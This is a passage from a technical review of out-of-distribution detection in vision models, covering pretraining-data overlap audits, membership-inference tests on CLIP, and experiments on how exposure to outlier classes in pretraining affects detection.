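Ramos and colleagues also tested whether the leaked images were easier for a model to classify. An open version of CLIP trained on LAION classified 54.18% of ImageNet validation images correctly without being trained on that task. Its accuracy was 67.65% on the soft-leaked images, compared with 54.84% on a random sample of the same size. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, since widely copied images may also be clearer or more typical. Excluding the soft-leaked images lowered overall accuracy by only 0.64 percentage points.

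The same audit helps interpret Miyai and colleagues' experiments, which used held-out ImageNet photographs as exposed outliers. Of ImageNet's validation images, 1.58% have an identical copy in ImageNet's training set and another 1.78% have a near-identical one. If the outliers are typical of the validation set, about 3% of them have such a copy. AUROC is an average over OOD inputs, so these copies could change it by about three points at most. Any larger effect must come from exposure to the class or style.

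### What audits cover

Developers can search their training data for overlap with test sets even if they do not publish that data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, checks the model's 400 million training image-text pairs for overlap with 35 test datasets. For each dataset, CLIP's developers inspected the nearest neighbours and set a similarity threshold by hand. The median overlap was 2.2%, and nine datasets had none. The overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest estimated gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap.

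The highest overlap, 21.5%, was on Country211, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, but the gain in accuracy was only 0.2 points. CLIP's developers suggest the gain was small because the duplicates' captions often did not mention the location. This supports the distinction between image-only and full leakage.

The developers acknowledge two weaknesses in their audit. They could not check how many duplicates their detector missed among 400 million images, and the overlapping images may differ from the rest in difficulty. For example, many of the supposed duplicates in one video dataset were black transition frames. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) raises the second weakness as an objection. It removed test images that resembled a small known part of CLIP's training data and concluded that overlap had helped CLIP on natural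 changes of image style. The full training data could contain more such overlap.

For one dataset, MNIST, CLIP's developers searched for similar images rather than only duplicates. MNIST contains handwritten digits and is a common far-OOD set. They found almost no images that resembled the digits in appearance and in meaning, which is much stronger evidence of non-exposure than finding no copies. CLIP classified only 88% of the digits correctly, fewer than a simple linear classifier trained on raw pixels.

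There appears to be no comparable audit for the outlier sets that researchers use most often with ImageNet-1K. *MOS* (2021) assembled them from iNaturalist, Places, SUN and Textures. *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives their sizes: 10,000 images each from the first three, and all 5,640 images of Textures. The curators selected concepts that do not overlap with ImageNet-1K, which concerns the ID classes and not the pretraining data. (Some ID objects remain in the sets anyway, which is a separate fault.)

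The closest evidence covers two of the four source datasets. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) notes that CLIP's audit found no overlap that significantly improved accuracy on Textures. For Places, Ramos and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found less than 1% overlap between its validation set and a collection of Instagram images, but those images were used to train a different model. Neither result establishes whether CLIP's training data included the wildflower picture or covers other pictures of its species.

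Class-level exposure is easier to check when the pretraining data has labels. *In or Out?* describes 700,000 photographs from 1,316 species, which were chosen because they are not classes in ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21K has therefore not been trained on these species as labelled classes, though some could appear in the background of other pictures. Web captions are harder to check because a search for a species name would miss photographs captioned only "pretty flower".

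### Guessing from the model's behaviour

If the training data is secret, an outside auditor may have only the model. Auditors can use membership inference to estimate from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. Researchers call these methods attacks because they can reveal private data. The simplest attack on CLIP measures the similarity between the wildflower photograph and its caption. Training increases this similarity for pairs in the training data, so the attack classifies the pair as a member if its similarity exceeds a threshold.

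A clear photograph and its accurate caption can also have high similarity even if CLIP never trained on them. Researchers therefore need to test an attack on known members and non-members from the same source, but few large models come with such a held-out set. Many studies collected non-members from other sources, and these differed from the members in more than whether the model had trained on them.

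*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) exposed the problem by using "blind" attacks, which never query the model and use only the text of each item, such as its dates or word choice. These beat the best published attacks on eight evaluation sets. The table shows the share of members that each attack identified at a fixed false-alarm rate on non-members.

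| Evaluation set | False alarms | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.4% |
| Multi-Webdata (captioned images) | 1% | 40.3% | 83.5% |
| Gutenberg (books) | 1% | 18.8% | 59.6% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | 1% | 2.5% | 9.9% |

On some of the other sets the margin was tiny, for example an AUROC of 79.9% against 79.6%. But a blind attack should do no better than chance in a fair test.

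The clues were often simple. WikiMIA's members are pages about events before 2017, and its non-members are from 2023 or later, so checking the latest date in the text identifies 52.3% of members. The LAION-MI team tried to match the two groups, but translated the non-members' captions with a program that cannot produce a non-breaking space, a special character that appears in 0.30% of the members' captions. Das and colleagues show that these tests cannot distinguish membership from differences between the datasets, but they do not show that the published attacks detect no membership at all.

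In *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, Gomez (2026) trained a CLIP model on 400 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, an open web collection, after setting aside a random portion as non-members. Members and non-members therefore had the same origin and processing. Gomez compared the results with those of the older test, which uses LAION for members and other datasets for non-members. The table gives the AUROC for telling members from non-members, for models of the same architecture.

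| Method | Different datasets | Same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Blind text classifier | 98.42% | 50.09% |
| Image-text similarity | 75.93% | 51.12% |
| Weakly supervised attack | 93.49% | 50.07% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 98.27% | 52.63% |
| Loss and gradient | 88.84% | 53.48% |

In the older test, the attacks could succeed by telling two datasets apart. With matched data, only Gomez's own method, which uses the training loss and its gradient, was reliably better than chance. Its score of 53.48% is far too low to classify a single photograph.

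Part of the reason is the size of the training data. Each of N training pairs contributes about 1/N of every pass through the data, so after T passes its influence is on the order of T/N. Gomez proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the average similarity gap between members and non-members shrinks at this rate. In his experiments, the AUROC of the similarity attack fell from 94.1% with 4 million training pairs to 62.5% with 40 million and 51.1% with 400 million. The proof does not cover attacks that use gradients or look for small memorised details, such as a face.

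Using Monte Carlo dropout to measure exposure creates a further problem, because it is also a standard method for detecting OOD inputs. It runs the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and averages the scores. If a researcher used this score to decide which outliers were exposed, and then tested whether exposure affects detection, the two measurements would be related by construction, since the "exposed" outliers would be those that a detector would already score as familiar.

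### Testing whole datasets

Dataset inference can strengthen a weak signal by combining the membership scores of many items and comparing them with scores from a reference set that the model was not trained on. In the iNaturalist case, an auditor might compare all 10,000 plant photographs with new photographs of the same species. The comparison is valid only if the two sets differ only in possible membership. If the new photographs were taken with newer phone cameras, for example, the test could wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the original ones.

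In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) found that this happens with language models. They tested three detection methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. For example, OLMo 2, whose developers document its training data, was not trained on the training portions of MMLU or DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, but a dataset-inference method falsely detected both in all three sizes of the model. The likely cause is that the test portions, which served as the reference, differ from the training portions in style or difficulty.

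A second method generates synthetic text, so it needs no real reference data. With only 2,000 documents per set, the synthetic text was so unlike the original that a simple classifier could usually tell them apart without using the audited model. Training the generator on much more data raised the number of correct results from 12 to 23 out of 32, but a typical benchmark is too small to provide that much data.

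The third method, CoDeC, measures how often a model becomes less confident about an item after seeing another example from the same dataset. An example should help with unfamiliar material but add little to familiar material. CoDeC could not separate the training and test portions of a dataset. This matters less for exposure research than for finding leaked test questions, because both portions match the pretraining data in domain. Its scores were higher on average for pretraining sources than for unseen benchmarks, but individual datasets overlapped too much for a firm conclusion. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can supplement records of the training data but cannot replace them.

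### Open and undisclosed corpora

For an open corpus such as LAION, anyone can search for the wildflower and publish the matches for others to check. Finding a copy is strong evidence of exposure, but finding none is weaker evidence against it because retrieval misses some copies. Open collections also lose images over time. CommonPool distributes web addresses instead of images, and Gomez could download only about 80% of the samples he requested. An auditor who searches the remaining images might miss a photograph that an earlier model trained on.

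When a corpus is undisclosed, outsiders depend on the developers' audits, any part of the data that is public, and dates. A photograph taken after data collection ended cannot be in the corpus. CLIP's developers relied on this for two of the nine datasets without overlap, which contain material created after their cutoff. A date rules out the exact item and copies of it, but even if a photograph of the wildflower is new, the corpus may still contain older photographs of the same species. To establish that a class is absent, researchers need access to the corpus, or a model retrained on data from which they have removed the class.

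## How exposure can make detection worse

The main evidence that exposure can harm detection comes from 2023 experiments by Miyai and colleagues with linear probes on ImageNet-pretrained backbones. They called outliers that resemble the pretraining data PT-OOD, short for "pre-trained OOD". In one test, the detector did no better than chance at telling held-out ImageNet photographs from images of its own task.

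### The experiment

All the main backbones were pretrained on ImageNet-1K, but by different methods. Four are ResNet-50 networks, one supervised and three self-supervised (BYOL, SwAV and MoCo v2). The other three, one supervised and two self-supervised (iBOT and DINO), are small vision transformers (ViT-S), which have about as many parameters as a ResNet-50 but process an image as a grid of patches. Larger pretraining sets exist, but few public self-supervised models use them, so ImageNet-1K allowed the fairest comparison between methods.

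Miyai and colleagues froze each backbone and trained linear probes for up to four tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (objects) and Food-101 (dishes). They assembled two sets of exposed outliers, ImageNet-30 and ImageNet-20-O, from ImageNet's validation images and an expanded ImageNet test set. The backbones had trained on other photographs of the same classes, but not on these. They removed classes that overlapped with the task, which for CIFAR-100 left 13 of the 30 classes in ImageNet-30, including acorns, hourglasses and toasters. Because CIFAR-100 has classes such as "man" and "woman", they also dropped photographs likely to show people.

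The unexposed outliers were LSUN-R and iSUN (two sets of scene photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels) and whichever CIFAR dataset did not define the task. The table gives AUROC for the CIFAR-100 task, with maximum softmax probability as the detection score. The last column is the exposed result minus the unexposed result.

| Backbone | ID accuracy | LSUN-R (unexposed) | ImageNet-30 (exposed) | Difference |
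|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 73.77% | 74.14% | 79.98% | +5.84 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 76.54% | 75.12% | 72.50% | −2.62 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 76.33% | 74.47% | 71.67% | −2.80 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 71.91% | 68.90% | 49.23% | −19.67 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 75.73% | 73.90% | 89.54% | +15.64 |
| ViT-S, iBOT | 78.45% | 79.66% | 55.51% | −24.15 |
| ViT-S, DINO | 76.49% | 78.19% | 56.62% | −21.57 |

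Exposed outliers were easier to detect than unexposed ones with both supervised backbones, but harder with all five self-supervised backbones. ID accuracy did not predict this difference. The iBOT backbone had the highest ID accuracy of the seven and the best AUROC on LSUN-R, but its AUROC on ImageNet-30 was close to chance.

Each of the seven differences has the same sign on CIFAR-10 as on CIFAR-100, and the CIFAR-10 values range from +5.43 for the supervised ResNet-50 to −18.18 for MoCo v2. But the smallest differences depend on the choice of outliers. With ImageNet-20-O in place of ImageNet-30, BYOL's difference on CIFAR-100 changes from −2.62 to +1.60, while those for MoCo v2, iBOT and DINO stay at −14 or below.

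Taken at face value, these numbers contradict the general form of Claim A, that exposure hides outliers. But exposure could still hide them from a softmax detector on certain self-supervised backbones.

### Other detectors and CLIP

Maximum softmax probability is a simple score, so a better one might have detected the exposed outliers. Miyai and colleagues tried several other scores that also rely on the probe. The table shows AUROC for CIFAR-100 against ImageNet-30, with ResNet-50 backbones.

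| Detector | Supervised | SwAV | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.98% | 71.67% | 49.23% |
| Largest logit | 89.11% | 74.08% | 35.80% |
| Energy | 90.36% | 73.82% | 34.94% |
| ReAct (energy after clipping extreme features) | 91.21% | 77.16% | 41.02% |
| GradNorm (size of the gradient) | 82.45% | 64.80% | 17.24% |
| DICE (energy after removing unimportant weights) | 98.67% | 96.70% | 63.65% |
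| Softmax with a three-layer classifier | 72.22% | 71.96% | 49.10% |

Most of the newer scores improved on softmax for the supervised backbone but did worse for MoCo v2. An AUROC of 34.94% for energy means an ImageNet photograph usually had a higher score than a CIFAR-100 image. Since the energy score grows with the overall size of the logits, the outliers must usually have produced larger logits than the images the probe was trained on.

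SwAV's gap to the supervised backbone is at least partly due to the detector, since DICE brings SwAV within two points. Replacing the linear layer with a three-layer classifier also nearly closes the gap on CIFAR-100, but only because the supervised backbone gets worse. MoCo v2 remains far behind the supervised backbone with every detector.

Miyai and colleagues also fitted probes to CLIP. They assumed that its 400 million web images cover most natural photographs, so they counted iNaturalist, Places and SUN as exposed, along with the two ImageNet sets. With a ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10 as the task, CLIP's AUROC was 61% to 69% across the five sets, compared with 87% to 96% for the supervised backbone. The next table gives results on three of the sets for a larger transformer, ViT-B/16, with CIFAR-100 as the task. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a dataset of about two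 billion image-text pairs.

| Backbone | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.42% | 84.78% | 81.91% |
| CLIP | 68.04% | 71.66% | 61.09% |
| OpenCLIP | 73.54% | 80.06% | 73.05% |

The CLIP experiment included no unexposed outliers, so it cannot show whether CLIP has trouble with exposed outliers in particular or with outliers in general. OpenCLIP detected all five outlier sets better than CLIP did, even though its training set is about five times as large and probably covers more of the outliers. This doesn't rule out a harmful effect of exposure, because the two training sets also differ in content.

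### The proposed mechanism

Miyai and colleagues attribute the gap to how each kind of pretraining arranges features. Supervised pretraining pulls photographs of the same class together, so hourglasses form a compact cluster that a linear layer could easily separate from other classes. This cluster lies outside the regions that the probe confidently assigns to ID classes. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't force hourglasses together, so their features scatter, and some fall well inside the region for an ID class.

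The cat-and-truck probe from the earlier two-feature example can illustrate this. Its logits are 2a for "cat" and −2a for "truck", and it ignores the second feature, b. Suppose the detector accepts any input with a softmax confidence of at least 0.96, which means a is above about 0.8 or below about −0.8. On a graph with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, these limits are two vertical lines. The detector flags every input between them and accepts every input outside them, whatever the value of b. The table shows where five hourglass photographs fall on this graph under each kind of pretraining.

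| Hourglass | Compact features (a, b) | Confidence | Scattered features (a, b) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.2, 3.0) | 0.69 | (−1.5, 2.0) | above 0.99 |
| 2 | (−0.1, 2.9) | 0.60 | (−0.6, 3.5) | 0.92 |
| 3 | (0, 3.2) | 0.50 | (0.1, 1.0) | 0.60 |
| 4 | (0.1, 3.0) | 0.60 | (0.9, 2.8) | 0.97 |
| 5 | (0.2, 3.1) | 0.69 | (1.8, 3.2) | above 0.99 |

The detector flags all five hourglasses when their features form a compact cluster. When the features are scattered, it accepts the first as a truck and the fourth and fifth as cats.

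The explanation also requires the compact cluster to sit between the ID regions. If the cluster moved two units to the right, the detector would accept all five hourglasses as cats. Supervised pretraining gives some reason to expect the cluster to sit between the regions, because the network had to learn to tell apart ImageNet's hourglass, cat and truck classes. That reason applies only to outliers whose classes had labels in pretraining.

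Direct evidence for the mechanism is limited. Histograms in the study show that all the ResNet-50 backbones are about equally confident on CIFAR-10 images, but the self-supervised ones are also highly confident on many ImageNet-30 photographs. The histograms confirm that exposed outliers enter the accepted regions, but they do not show that scattered features are the cause. The study illustrates the clusters with a schematic drawing because the usual methods of reducing features to two dimensions do not preserve the probe's decision boundaries.

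Scattering also does not require exposure. A self-supervised backbone that had never trained on hourglasses might scatter them just as widely.

### Whether exposure is the cause

The study varied the pretraining method and kept the exposure the same. Every ResNet-50 and ViT-S backbone in the main experiment learned from the same ImageNet images, so the results show that some methods handle ImageNet photographs much worse than others. Attributing MoCo v2's failure to exposure would require a second MoCo v2 backbone pretrained without the outlier classes. A later section covers controlled experiments of this kind.

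The exposed-minus-unexposed difference is a rough substitute for that comparison, but the two groups of outliers also differ in resolution. LSUN-R, iSUN and both CIFAR datasets consist of 32×32 images enlarged to 224×224, which makes them blurry, while the ImageNet photographs are sharp. As a result, only the exposed outliers differ from the ID images in sharpness on the CIFAR tasks, and only the unexposed outliers do on Caltech-101 and Food-101, where the ID images are sharp.

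The table repeats the subtraction for all four tasks with ResNet-50 backbones. The unexposed set is always iSUN, and the exposed set is ImageNet-30 except for Caltech-101, which uses ImageNet-20-O.

| Backbone | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | +7.27 | +6.21 | −1.54 | −4.36 |
| BYOL | −1.55 | −1.64 | −3.05 | −8.17 |
| SwAV | −5.42 | −2.55 | −6.34 | −7.63 |
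| MoCo v2 | −17.81 | −18.78 | −10.99 | −21.54 |

The supervised backbone's difference changes sign between the blurry tasks and the sharp ones. In both cases, the backbone was better at detecting the outliers that differed in sharpness from the ID images. Its positive difference on CIFAR is therefore only weak evidence that exposure made detection easier, and its negative difference on Food-101 is only weak evidence that exposure made it harder.

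MoCo v2's difference is large and negative on all four tasks. On CIFAR, MoCo v2 failed even though the outliers' sharpness could have made them easier to detect. Resolution might still contribute to the failure, because a sharp photograph may activate the backbone's features more strongly than an enlarged thumbnail and so produce larger logits. The energy results are consistent with this. A simple control would be to shrink the ImageNet photographs to 32×32 before enlarging them. Barkley and colleagues process all images this way in their small-image tests so that differences in resolution cannot make detection trivially easy.

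Labels are another confound. Supervised pretraining used labels for the classes that served as outliers, while self-supervised pretraining used the same images without labels. A test in Miyai and colleagues' appendix helps separate the effect of labels from that of resolution. It uses CIFAR-10 as the task, maximum softmax probability as the score, and photographs from iNaturalist and SUN as outliers. These photographs are sharp and resemble ImageNet in style but belong to none of its classes.

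| ResNet-50 backbone | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 95.77% | 87.31% | 89.85% |
| BYOL | 86.02% | 83.63% | 88.40% |
| SwAV | 81.05% | 87.45% | 88.69% |
| MoCo v2 | 69.39% | 73.79% | 78.69% |

When the outliers come from classes without pretraining labels, the supervised backbone loses six to eight points and its advantage over SwAV disappears. Much of that advantage on ImageNet-30 therefore seems to come from the labels. SwAV and MoCo v2 do better on the two sets that share only ImageNet's style, as the narrower version of Claim A predicts.

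However, the three outlier sets also differ in subject. ImageNet-30 includes alligators, which are closer to CIFAR-10's animals than wild plants are, so it could be the hardest set whether or not the backbone had been exposed to alligators. MoCo v2 is also still at least ten points behind the supervised backbone on iNaturalist and SUN, so exposure to the outliers' classes cannot explain all of MoCo v2's weakness.

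The backbones also differ in training length and settings. The self-supervised models trained for 200 to 800 epochs, or passes through the data, and the supervised ones used recent recipes for altering images and updating weights. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) found that newer versions of the models in torchvision, a widely used software library, classify ID images more accurately than the older ones but are significantly worse at OOD detection. They trace the drop to the training recipes. A gap in OOD detection between two backbones may therefore have little to do with whether either one used labels.

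Miyai and colleagues also tested full fine-tuning. With CIFAR-10 as the task and ImageNet-30 as OOD, MoCo v2's AUROC rose from 69.39% to 93.04%. The supervised ResNet-50's AUROC rose only from 95.77% to 97.09%, so the gap shrank from 26 points to four. They suggest that fine-tuning erased the backbone's information about the outliers. If so, the experiment comes close to removing the exposure after pretraining. But fine-tuning also reshapes the features to separate the ID classes, and that alone could have produced the improvement.

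### Nearest neighbours as a remedy

Miyai and colleagues propose ignoring the probe when deciding whether an input is OOD and instead applying nearest-neighbour distance directly to the frozen backbone's features. In the hourglass example, this distance takes into account b, which the probe ignores. The scattered hourglass closest to the ID classes, at (0.1, 1.0), is 1.35 from the average cat at (1, 0), while the atypical cat from the earlier example is 1.02 away. A distance detector with a threshold just high enough to accept the atypical cat would therefore flag all five hourglasses.

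The table gives AUROC for softmax followed by nearest-neighbour distance. The outliers are ImageNet-30 for CIFAR-100 and Food-101, and ImageNet-20-O for Caltech-101.

| Backbone | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 79.98% / 100.00% | 93.57% / 99.94% | 97.52% / 97.93% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 72.50% / 100.00% | 86.96% / 99.85% | 94.83% / 97.40% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 71.67% / 100.00% | 83.12% / 99.86% | 92.12% / 96.21% |
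| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 49.23% / 100.00% | 68.66% / 99.77% | 85.36% / 96.36% |
| ViT-S, supervised | 89.54% / 100.00% | 88.78% / 99.81% | 98.61% / 98.56% |
| ViT-S, iBOT | 55.51% / 99.95% | 86.52% / 99.82% | 95.77% / 97.13% |
| ViT-S, DINO | 56.62% / 100.00% | 83.98% / 99.85% | 94.73% / 97.89% |

The near-perfect scores for every backbone on CIFAR-100 may partly reflect image resolution, because a detector that responded only to blur could separate enlarged CIFAR images from sharp ImageNet photographs. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, where both sets of images are equally blurry, nearest-neighbour distance scored between 77% and 84% on the four ResNet-50 backbones, compared with 85% to 88% for softmax. The two datasets also have similar classes, so resolution may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

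In *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a much larger CLIP backbone. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the distance to the single nearest neighbour gave an AUROC of 87.6%, and softmax from a linear probe gave 94.1%. Softmax was still the weakest of the three probe-based scores they tried, behind energy at 96.3% and a variant of Mahalanobis distance at 97.3%.

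Caltech-101 is a better test of the remedy because both its images and the ImageNet outliers are sharp pictures of objects. Nearest-neighbour distance raised MoCo v2's AUROC by 11 points, which cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs by about three-quarters. The gain was smaller for backbones that already did well, and the supervised ViT-S did not gain at all. The method came close to 100% on Food-101, where the ID images are not blurry, but that task is probably easier because a detector only has to distinguish food from everything else. The remedy seems to work on exposed outliers, but the CIFAR results exaggerate how well it works.

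Its success also limits what information exposure could be obscuring. Even in the MoCo v2 backbone's feature space, ImageNet photographs lie far from the ID examples. The probe discards this information because it needs only the directions that separate the ID classes.

Nearest-neighbour distance helped CLIP less on the sharper images. On Caltech-101, it raised CLIP's AUROC from 86.37% to 90.36%, still well below the 97.52% that the supervised ResNet-50 reached with softmax.

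Because a developer cannot know which outliers will arrive, Miyai and colleagues also looked for a detector that works on both exposed and unexposed outliers. The best was ViM, which combines a feature-based score with the probe's logits. With CIFAR-10 as the task, it scored 100% on ImageNet-30 and about 90% on CIFAR-100 with every ResNet-50 backbone. The ImageNet-30 result has the same resolution problem as the nearest-neighbour results, but the CIFAR-100 result does not. ViM also does not need to compare each new input with the stored ID examples, which is the main practical drawback of nearest-neighbour detection.

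### Newer backbones and other tuning methods

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the study. The 2024 survey by Lu and colleagues lists PT-OOD detection as a separate task and restates the finding without retesting it. Miyai and colleagues say on their repository page they will publish the code and datasets once the paper is accepted, and the page lists no releases. Later work has tested parts of the argument on other models.

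The CLIP result depends heavily on the task. Adaloglou and colleagues trained a probe on a CLIP ViT-B backbone with ImageNet-1K as ID. Using energy as the score, they measured an AUROC of 95.72% on iNaturalist and 90.03% on SUN. Miyai and colleagues had found 71.66% and 61.09% with CIFAR-100 as ID and softmax as the score. CLIP's pretraining data was the same in both cases, so exposure alone cannot explain the difference. Some of it may come from the change of score, and some from the ID data, which in the ImageNet experiment has ten times as many classes and no resolution gap with the outliers.

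*COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) also reports that CLIP probes are generally strong on far-OOD inputs, while standard classifiers trained or fine-tuned end to end had more potential on near-OOD inputs.

Self-supervised backbones do not always fail with softmax either. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) compares ways of training a probe on one of the largest versions of DINOv3, a recent self-supervised image model. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the best probe had a softmax FPR95 of 1.6%. With CIFAR-100 as ID and house numbers as OOD, its FPR95 was 17.9%, against 25.6% and 27.6% for two other probes on the same features. How the probe is trained can therefore make a sizeable difference even when the backbone and its exposure stay fixed.

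Tests of feature-based detection on newer models have given mixed results. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several frozen backbones with ImageNet-1K as ID. Nearest-neighbour distance on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, had an average FPR95 of 29.27% on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. SigCLIP, a model trained on images and text, had 54.23% with the best of four scores. On two harder sets with images closer to the ID classes, the figures were 8.9% and 77.17%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that captions teach CLIP-style models too little about fine visual detail. If they are right, feature-based detection works only when pretraining has captured the details that distinguish an outlier from an ID class.

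*How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from 296 transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. After CLIP pretraining, feature-based detectors such as Mahalanobis distance commonly accepted more than 90% of the outliers in NINCO, a hand-cleaned set with many near-OOD classes, and logit-based scores did better. After supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21K, Mahalanobis distance gave the best results in the study, with false-positive rates below 30%. But some of the same detectors accepted 20% to 80% of simple synthetic images such as noise, which a score based on the largest logit rejected almost perfectly. Because these models were fine-tuned and the distance was Mahalanobis, the result is more a reason for caution about feature-based detection in general than a test of Miyai and colleagues' version.

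Two other comparisons support their emphasis on the backbone. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) found larger differences between self-supervised encoders than between detection methods that use no labels. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that one model can beat another by more than ten points in classification accuracy without being better at detection.

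Results on fine-tuning are mixed. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K and found that detection declined on three of four OOD datasets, whereas Müller and Hein found that fine-tuning consistently improved detection with Mahalanobis distance for the ImageNet-21K models they checked. Adaloglou and colleagues report that linear probing beats fine-tuning by an average of 7.3 AUROC points on a large CLIP model, but they scored the probes with energy and the fine-tuned models with softmax, so the choice of score may explain part of the gap. With only a few ID examples per class, *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that nearest-neighbour distance works at least as well on the pretrained model as on a fully fine-tuned one. None of these comparisons separates exposed outliers from unexposed ones, so they cannot confirm that fine-tuning helps by erasing the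 effects of exposure.

Some methods fall between these extremes. LoRA, for example, keeps the pretrained weights frozen and trains small matrices that modify their effect. Miyai and colleagues left such methods to future work. *EulerLoRA* (2026) tests several versions of LoRA with CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, and reports AUROCs between 92.96% and 95.22%. The house numbers are low-resolution images unlike typical ImageNet photographs, so these results provide little evidence about exposed outliers.

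*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) offers a better setting for testing newer backbones. Its OOD images come from ImageNet's own validation set, the same source as the ID images, which reduces the resolution problem. It includes linear probes on frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, but its backbones still differ in pretraining method, data and size.

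## How exposure can make detection better

A detector can only use distinctions that the backbone's features contain. The network from Li and colleagues that could not tell dogs from cats still sorted 95% of test images correctly into airplanes, cats and trucks. Fur and legs, which dogs also have, are enough to tell a cat from a truck.

A logit-based score has the same limitation, because the final layer computes the logits from the same features. In another of the paper's tests, a small network was trained on automobiles and trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks with almost the same confidence as it did real trucks.

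Suppose a developer had instead started from a backbone pretrained on labelled pictures that included dogs. To sort those pictures, the backbone would have needed features that separate dogs from cats. If the developer then froze the backbone, it would keep those features for the three-class task, and a distance-based detector could use them. This is the reasoning behind the second premise of Claim B. But pretraining on similar animals, such as wolves and foxes, might have taught the backbone much the same features, as with the apples in the earlier discussion of that claim.

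### How much of the error lies in the features

Li and colleagues estimate how much a backbone's features limit detection by training an "oracle". They extract features from ID and OOD images, train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart, and test it on held-out features. A developer could not build this detector in practice, because it needs examples of the outliers it is meant to detect. The oracle's AUROC approximates the best result any detector could get from those features, but a linear classifier can miss a curved boundary.

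The rest of the error comes from using the features badly. Mahalanobis distance uses every direction in feature space, including many that do not help detect the outliers at hand. To measure how much this hurts detection, Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which features vary most. They ran it on ID and OOD features together, kept whichever number of directions between 32 and 256 worked best, and computed the distance using only those directions.

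Suppose Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 78%, the version with selected directions 90%, and the oracle 92%. Mahalanobis distance is then 22 points short of 100%. Of these, 8 points come from features that do not separate the images at all, 12 from irrelevant directions, and 2 from other causes.

For four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, selecting feature directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the best directions depended on the outliers. With a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped most on one OOD dataset made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Pretraining on the outliers could therefore give a backbone the features needed for detection without enabling a detector to find them.

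A test of 12 models suggests that this often happens. The models ranged from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large self-supervised transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes outside ImageNet-1K. The oracle's error fell only slowly as models grew and was still above 5% for the largest DINOv2 model. The best of six ordinary detectors was always worse than the oracle, but selecting directions closed much of the gap.

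The error rates of ordinary detectors also remained high. The table gives the FPR95 for three of the models that Li and colleagues tested with logit-based scores, again with ImageNet-OOD as the outliers.

| Model | Maximum softmax probability | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2% | 44.8% |

The large DINOv2 model still accepted about half of the outliers, even though its internet-scale pretraining probably covered most of these classes. The three models also differ in size and training method, so the improvement down the table cannot be credited to exposure alone.

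### A test set drawn from the pretraining data

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reported that pretraining improves detection, as did *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021). *In or Out?* lists the 2021 paper among several studies that found vision transformers exceptionally good at out-of-distribution detection. It also repeats the caution that when CIFAR-10 is the task and CIFAR-100 supplies the outliers, a backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21K has an advantage that may have little to do with detecting novelty, because many CIFAR-100 classes are also ImageNet-21K classes.

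Li and colleagues came across a similar overlap when they compared 54 public models with nine types of architecture. All the models finished their training on ImageNet-1K, but they arrived there by six routes:

- ImageNet-1K only
- ImageNet-21K first
- ImageNet-12K, a subset of ImageNet-21K, first
- CLIP pretraining on LAION first
- CLIP pretraining on LAION, followed by ImageNet-21K
- self-supervised pretraining on a billion Instagram images

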